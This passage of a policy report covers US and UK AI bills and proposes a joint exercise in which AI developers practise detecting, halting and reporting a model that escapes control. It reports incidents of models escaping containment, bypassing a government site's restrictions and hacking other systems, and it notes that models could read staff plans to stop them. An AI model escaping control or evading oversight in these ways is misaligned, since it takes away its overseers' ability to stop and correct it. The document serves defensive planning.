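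Published proposals for AI have tended to use government-licensed private regulators. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that developers buy oversight from competing private regulators. The government would license the regulators and hold them to outcomes it had set. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year.

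Competition among these private regulators may encourage better methods, but it also lets developers choose the most lenient one. The government has to notice this and withdraw that regulator's licence, which takes almost as much expertise as inspecting the models directly. Competing regulators would also be poorly suited to running a joint exercise, since each would know only its own clients.

INPO's model suits an exercise better. One body observes every company, experienced people from rival companies judge the performance, and chief executives hear the results in private. AI developers could copy the private briefing without waiting for a law. They would still need a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because without a public authority prepared to act, a chief executive could ignore the other five without penalty.

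Many politicians reject the idea that AI companies can supervise themselves. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, compares self-supervision to Congress's failure to regulate social media and calls for independent monitors inside every developer. The policy plan *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) objects that companies now write their own safeguards and that outsiders usually step in only after something has gone wrong. It proposes resident examiners and a hazard scale for AI models, based on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens.

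Critics also suspect companies of writing weak rules in advance. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models even harder to block. This is one journalist's view, though many AI safety advocates shared it.

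These objections are strongest against a body that decides whether a company may release a model, which an exercise organiser does not do. If the industry captures the organiser, the likely harm is an easy scenario and a flattering report, which could make executives and officials overconfident. Giving outsiders control of the scenario and the report would address this, and the companies could still handle recruitment and logistics.

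If Congress gave a private body the power to punish AI companies, a federal agency would need to have the final say over its decisions, as FERC does over NERC's, for legal reasons too. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA, a private regulator, probably could not expel a broker through its fast-track procedure before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision.

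### What the bills in Congress would change

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws. Any of them would give an exercise organiser an obvious federal partner, but Hashim and colleagues do not describe a joint exercise among the bills' main provisions.

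The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version, which included independent audits and incident reporting for the largest developers, in July 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who worked on that version, has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new one. The bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so a company could reveal a weakness during an exercise with less fear of admitting a violation, but the organiser would have less help getting it fixed.

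Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The regulator could make approval conditional on taking part in an exercise, which would solve the problem of getting developers to attend.

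A licensing law would also make it harder for developers to be candid. A developer with an application pending won't want the regulator to see that its staff spent six hours looking for someone who could authorise a shutdown. The organiser would need a separation like the one between the E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff, preferably one that Congress had written into law. FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on independent organisations to check developers. If those organisations also ran the exercise, they would need the same separation within their own staff.

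The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, outlined the bill on 19 November, and the bill's sponsors have since issued a discussion draft. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah is its only Republican backer.

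It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. An exercise report could then become evidence in a lawsuit. If a company learned in March that it had no reliable way to recall a model from its customers' servers, and the model caused damage in June, the victims would want to read the report. Companies might therefore avoid testing for such faults. Congress could bar the use of exercise records in lawsuits but let victims use the company's other documents, including those showing whether it fixed the fault.

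The bill's emergency powers are the best argument for holding an exercise early. The commerce secretary's power to order a halt would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. In the meantime, the secretary could stop a model before the evaluators and safety standards were in place, and companies might not know what the order meant. In a tabletop exercise, participants could work through a draft order, as utilities have done with grid security emergency orders. They could ask whether a halt covers training as well as public use, and whether the company may keep one copy running to investigate the fault.

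A separate bill, which Representative Ted Lieu proposed in July 2026, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, a company could receive an order from one department while negotiating with the other, and it would be better to discover this in an exercise than in a real emergency.

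Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force, without waiting for Congress, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors could check whether companies act on an exercise's recommendations, if the companies agree to show them the results.

### What the Manchester Compact would change

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

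The compact is still a proposal. Britain is putting it ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the institute will probably have to rely on companies' goodwill for some time. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

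Chinese developers would also be relevant to an exercise, since the South Korean attack combined Chinese and American models. But American developers are unlikely to discuss their weaknesses in front of Chinese competitors, and both governments would probably forbid it. Foreign agencies could observe part of an exercise, as four did in 2024, without seeing any company's results.

The compact could make a much smaller exercise possible. If each country named an office to receive urgent reports about AI incidents, an organiser could phone all of them on the same night with a short fictional report. No company would have to reveal anything. The organiser would only need to record who answered, whether that person understood the message, and how long it took to reach someone who could order a model shut down.

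## Designing a first exercise for AI developers

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI reached the internet from a training environment the company had meant to keep offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

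In July, OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and is scored on the results. OpenAI later suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks after incidents with its own models.

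OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself breaks down. The system supports the wider set of safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene, so if staff take two hours to decide, the model keeps running for those two hours. The system covers research work, so the company needs other ways to stop a model that customers are already using.

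California requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines a plan in which staff judge how severe an incident is, investigate and contain it, and work out which authorities to inform. The framework mentions no rehearsals of the plan, although OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss scenarios in preparedness exercises. A joint exercise could show whether the plan works when a company loses control of a model.

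### Who plays, and for how long

The design below is an original proposal that nobody has adopted or tested. It assumes six developers, three cloud companies that rent computers to them, and an organiser independent enough to control the scenario and the report. Staff would play inside their own companies on 14 and 15 September 2027, and executives and officials would hold a tabletop exercise on the 16th. The first GridEx had eight months for planning, so an organiser allowing the same time would have to start in January 2027.

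| Choice | Experience from GridEx |
|---|---|
| Two days of play in normal workplaces | In 2011, grid and IT staff at several utilities worked on a security incident together for the first time |
| Executive tabletop the next day | Since 2021, executives have been able to follow their company's play first |
| The person who can order a halt stays on call during play | Executives at a separate tabletop can't affect the operators' decisions |
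| Main events at the same minute everywhere, with local detail | Local versions of the scenario make results hard to compare |
| Cloud companies play themselves | Utilities had to simulate absent Reliability Coordinators in 2011 |
| Final materials three months ahead | Planners complained that materials arrived late |
| No long build-up before play | Participants found Move 0 too long |
| Two observers in each company | NERC relies on surveys that most organisations don't answer |
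| Organiser can't pass results to regulators | Lawyers worry about NERC's enforcement role |

AI developers depend on cloud companies much as power stations depend on gas pipelines. Several developers rent computers from the same few companies, and a developer that can't stop a job on a rented machine needs the owner to do it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require companies that host and run models to secure the systems they control. An exercise could test the more basic question of whether a developer can reach a cloud engineer with the authority to act at short notice.

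Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers and also train AI models, so their cloud staff would learn about a competitor's emergency. Only their security and operations staff should play the cloud role, and they should agree not to share what they learn with the people who build their companies' models. The developers already trust these companies with their most valuable files, which should make the agreement easier to reach.

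AI companies can make one part of their exercise more realistic than utilities can. A utility can't disconnect a real substation for practice, but a developer can run a harmless old model on a dummy task and have staff stop it with the company's real halt system.

### Five moves

Each developer plays as if the affected model were its own. The model is unreleased, but employees use it for coding and a few customers are testing it. All six developers' models have the same flaw because the companies bought practice tasks for reinforcement learning from the same fictional supplier. A shared cause is plausible because Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their real incidents.

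Players don't know about the supplier at the start and can find out only by comparing information with competitors. As in GridEx, the event list describes what staff would notice but not how to cause it.

Move 1 starts at 10 a.m. on the first day with three ambiguous reports. The monitoring system sends an alert that the model has opened files unrelated to its task. An employee complains that a cancelled job still seems to be running, and a small web company emails the support desk about odd traffic from the developer. The on-call safety researcher, the security duty officer and the support desk each have only one of these reports. They have to decide whether this is an incident and who is in charge of it. For this move's outside call, they ask the web company for its records.

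The planner also sends a false alarm that morning, so players can't do well by declaring an emergency after every message. The company's own rules may help them. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

By Move 2, late that morning, the cancelled job's status reads "stopped" but the computing bill is still rising. The research lead, the infrastructure engineers and the executive on call must decide whether to halt one job, every copy of the model, or every model with similar training. The last option is the safest, but it would stop most of the company's research. The planner then announces that the executive is on a flight, and players have to find out whether a deputy can give the order.

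Once someone gives it, engineers stop the dummy job with the real halt system. The planner then tells them to assume that the automatic method has failed, as it did at OpenAI in September, and they repeat the halt with the backup method. They also phone the cloud company's emergency desk, which can check independently whether the machines are idle.

The cloud company calls back in the afternoon, at the start of Move 3. Its staff have found jobs that nobody recognises running in another country under the developer's account. They could belong to the model, a thief or an employee who forgot about a test. Security staff and lawyers at both companies must decide whether to keep a frozen copy of the jobs for investigators and whether to suspend the whole account. Suspending it would also shut down a hospital's appointment system, which uses one of the developer's older models. For its outside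 call, the developer phones the hospital to ask how long it can manage without the system.

All six developers reach this point at about the same time, so each cloud company may receive several urgent calls within an hour. The organiser can see whether each company's emergency desk handles the calls or starts putting people on hold.

On the second morning, in Move 4, a journalist asks about the hospital. The chief executive's office, the lawyers and the press team have to decide whom to warn before anyone knows the cause. They call the other five developers and the relevant government offices. If two developers compare the technical signs, the exercise's control team tells them about the shared supplier, and they can warn the rest. Otherwise, all six companies still have the flaw when the last move begins.

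Move 5 is set a week later. Engineers think they have fixed the fault, and customers want the model back. The safety team, the research lead and the chief executive must decide whether to restart the model, train a new one or abandon the project. Their outside call is to an independent reviewer, who asks for evidence that the fix works and that nobody has left a copy running.

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September. It said it would resume work after confirming the fix and doing more adversarial testing, and it decided to replace the affected model with one from a new training run. A week after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The most demanding of these documents is a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the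 risk is acceptable. In Move 5, each team writes a two-page safety case, and the reviewer looks for an assumption that nobody has tested.

### The executive tabletop

Executives and officials meet the next day, once the executives know what happened inside their own companies. They begin with the hospital. If the cloud companies can restore only some of the suspended services that evening, the executives need to agree on which customers come first and who has the authority to choose. They then work through a draft government order to halt the affected models, and officials rewrite any sentence that the six companies interpret differently.

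A joint pause is the hardest topic to discuss because of competition law. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. In the exercise, executives would therefore leave the decision on a pause to a government official.

### Which deadlines apply

During Move 4, players also have to work out what the law requires them to report. The main deadlines are short enough to matter in a week-long scenario.

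| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident covered by the act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cyber-security breach | 5 days |
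| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU deadlines are for a first report. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident without injuries can still count if the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company could therefore lose control of a model for a day without having to report it to the state.

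The scenario puts players close to this line. Nobody is hurt on the first day, but during Move 4 the planner reports that the hospital's outage may have delayed a patient's treatment. If the patient is in immediate danger, the company may have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the delay has already caused an injury, the company may have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The lawyers have to decide with incomplete medical information, as they probably would in a real incident.

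A company can meet every legal deadline and still fail to warn the people affected. OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026, but the authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI has since set voluntary targets of six business days for publishing an incident when the case is ready and twelve when it needs a minor investigation, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). These targets help researchers and the public, but they are too slow for the web company in Move 1, which needs a phone call that day.

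The organiser should ask a lawyer to check the table again shortly before play. California's rules are changing particularly fast. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety rules (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

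### Four times to measure

An exercise for AI developers should measure four things that GridEx's reports leave out, with the same start and end points in every company.

*Time to recognise* runs from the first warning in Move 1 until a named person declares an incident. *Time to halt* runs from that declaration until someone has independently confirmed that the last affected job has stopped. Observers also record when the halt order is given, to distinguish slow decisions from slow equipment.

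*Time to notify* runs from the declaration until a person who can act on the warning acknowledges it. Observers record the time separately for the cloud company, the other developers, the government and anyone the model has affected.

*Time to restart safely* is measured from the confirmed halt until the independent reviewer accepts the company's safety case. A short time is good only if the safety case is sound, so a company that restarts without the reviewer's agreement is recorded as failing rather than given a time.

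The times below are invented for three fictional companies.

| Invented result | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning to declaration | 10 min | 55 min | 25 min |
| Declaration to halt order | 140 min | 15 min | 20 min |
| Halt order to confirmed stop | 1 min | 9 min | 180 min |
| **First warning to confirmed stop** | **151 min** | **79 min** | **225 min** |
| Declaration to cloud company's reply | 30 min | 20 min | 170 min |
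| Declaration to another developer's reply | 26 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Halt to safe restart, in simulated days | Failed | 9 | 11 |

Company A has the best monitoring and the fastest halt system, yet its model runs almost twice as long as Company B's. Only one executive can order a halt, and staff spend most of the 140 minutes looking for that person's deputy. The company could fix this without buying new equipment by giving the on-call engineer authority to stop a model.

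Company B was slow to recognise the incident because its support desk didn't pass on the web company's email. Company C decided quickly, but the emergency number it had for its cloud company reached a sales office. C's engineers can't fix that alone, so the recommendation should go to both C and the cloud company.

Company A also failed in Move 5. It restarted the model after four simulated days, before the reviewer had accepted its safety case. If the organiser published only the time from halt order to confirmed stop, A would look like the safest of the three.

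The number of agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) also affects how much can go wrong before a halt. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematics problem. That many agents do 25,000 agent-hours of work in two and a half hours, and about 97 in 35 seconds. Observers should therefore record how many agents are running at each stage of the scenario, because a ten-minute delay matters far more with 10,000 agents than with ten.

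The organiser would keep a table like this private and publish only the median for each measure, then repeat the same timed test in the next exercise.

### Embedded evaluators as observers

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

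These evaluators would make good observers. They know the company's systems and staff, and they don't work for a competitor. They can also tell whether an engineer has confirmed a halt or only looked at a status page.

But embedded evaluators may become friendly with the people they are watching. They may also have a role in a real emergency, in which case they should be players. METR agreed to review real incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff might well receive a call during Move 5. The organiser could therefore pair one embedded evaluator with one observer of its own. Both would fill in the same form separately, and the organiser would investigate if their times differed by more than a few minutes. The organiser would send two observers to developers without embedded evaluators.

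METR would need to assign different people to Anthropic and OpenAI, so that no observer saw both companies' weaknesses. All observers should record times and decisions without judging whether a company has broken the law. This would protect candour and could also avoid a legal problem in California. The state revived SB 813 after it failed in 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it with a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. Recording times and decisions probably doesn't count as such an assessment, but a company could blur the distinction by using the results as proof of compliance.

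### A public register of recommendations

An AI exercise should have a public register of its recommendations from the start. GridEx appears to lack one. Each entry would list one responsible official, a due date and the evidence needed to close it. The entries below are invented examples.

| Recommendation | Owner | Due | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let on-call staff halt a model without an executive | Chief executive of each developer | 15 October 2027 | Repeat of Move 2 with the executives away |
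| Staff an emergency line for stopping jobs day and night | Head of security at each cloud company | 15 November 2027 | Three unannounced night calls |
| Agree on a template for a halt order | General counsel, Commerce Department | 31 March 2028 | Published template |
| Accept one incident form in place of several | Director of CAISI, with state offices | 30 September 2028 | Form in use |

The owner should control the staff and budget the work needs, as the chief executives behind cyber mutual assistance did. Companies could therefore finish the first two examples within weeks, but the fourth requires several governments to agree and may well miss its deadline.

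If an owner misses a date, the entry stays on the register with the word "overdue" and a short explanation. The organiser can leave out details that would help an attacker. For example, the public entry might read "repair a fault in the backup halt system", with the company's name and the details of the fault kept in a private annex. The public could still see whether anyone had fixed it.

### Objections

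A company might use the exercise mainly to reassure people. Staff could practise the five moves for a month and stop the dummy job in 20 seconds, and the press office could then announce that the company is ready for loss of control. PJM declared its region resilient after GridEx IV on similarly thin evidence. The organiser can make rehearsal harder by keeping one major event secret even from the planners and holding the night calls on random dates. It should also make companies agree not to advertise their results unless they publish all of them. Some false confidence would probably remain, because a company that does well in an exercise will find it hard not to feel safer.

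A record of weaknesses could also leak, and at an AI company it could leak to the models themselves. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's models can reach the company's Slack messages and source code once employees start using them for real work. If planners discuss the exercise on the same systems, the models they are preparing to stop could read the plan. Planners should therefore keep the event list, the observers' notes and the private annex out of training data and on separate computers that no AI model can access. This would slow planning, and planners would have to do much of the work without AI tools.

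The amount of staff time required seems reasonable. If each developer provided 40 players for two days and two planners for 60 days each, the six companies would spend 1,200 person-days in total. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work in 2026, according to Nolan, and a group that size works 1,200 person-days in eight working days. However, a joint exercise needs some of the same specialists who investigate real incidents. If a company has a serious incident the week before the exercise, it should be able to send a smaller team instead of dropping out.

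GridEx's two-year interval would be much too long for AI developers. OpenAI announced two pauses within six weeks in 2026 and expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). By a second exercise in 2029, companies would have replaced their models several times, and probably their halt systems too. A full exercise every year and a two-hour drill each quarter would suit them better. Each drill could consist of one unannounced halt of a dummy job and one call to a cloud company. Developers could also repeat the drill whenever they changed their halt systems.

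The scenario may also miss the real failure. According to OpenAI's report on the September incident, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. An August exercise based on this assumption would have prepared participants for the wrong emergency. GridEx V, held shortly before the pandemic, had the same problem on a larger scale.

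To reduce this risk, each developer could give the organiser a list of the main assumptions in its safety case before play. The organiser would secretly choose one and tell players during Move 2 that it no longer holds. Staff would then have to manage without the safeguard they trust most. They would still be unprepared for the failure of an assumption nobody had thought to write down, but they would have practised deciding to stop a model before understanding what was wrong with it.
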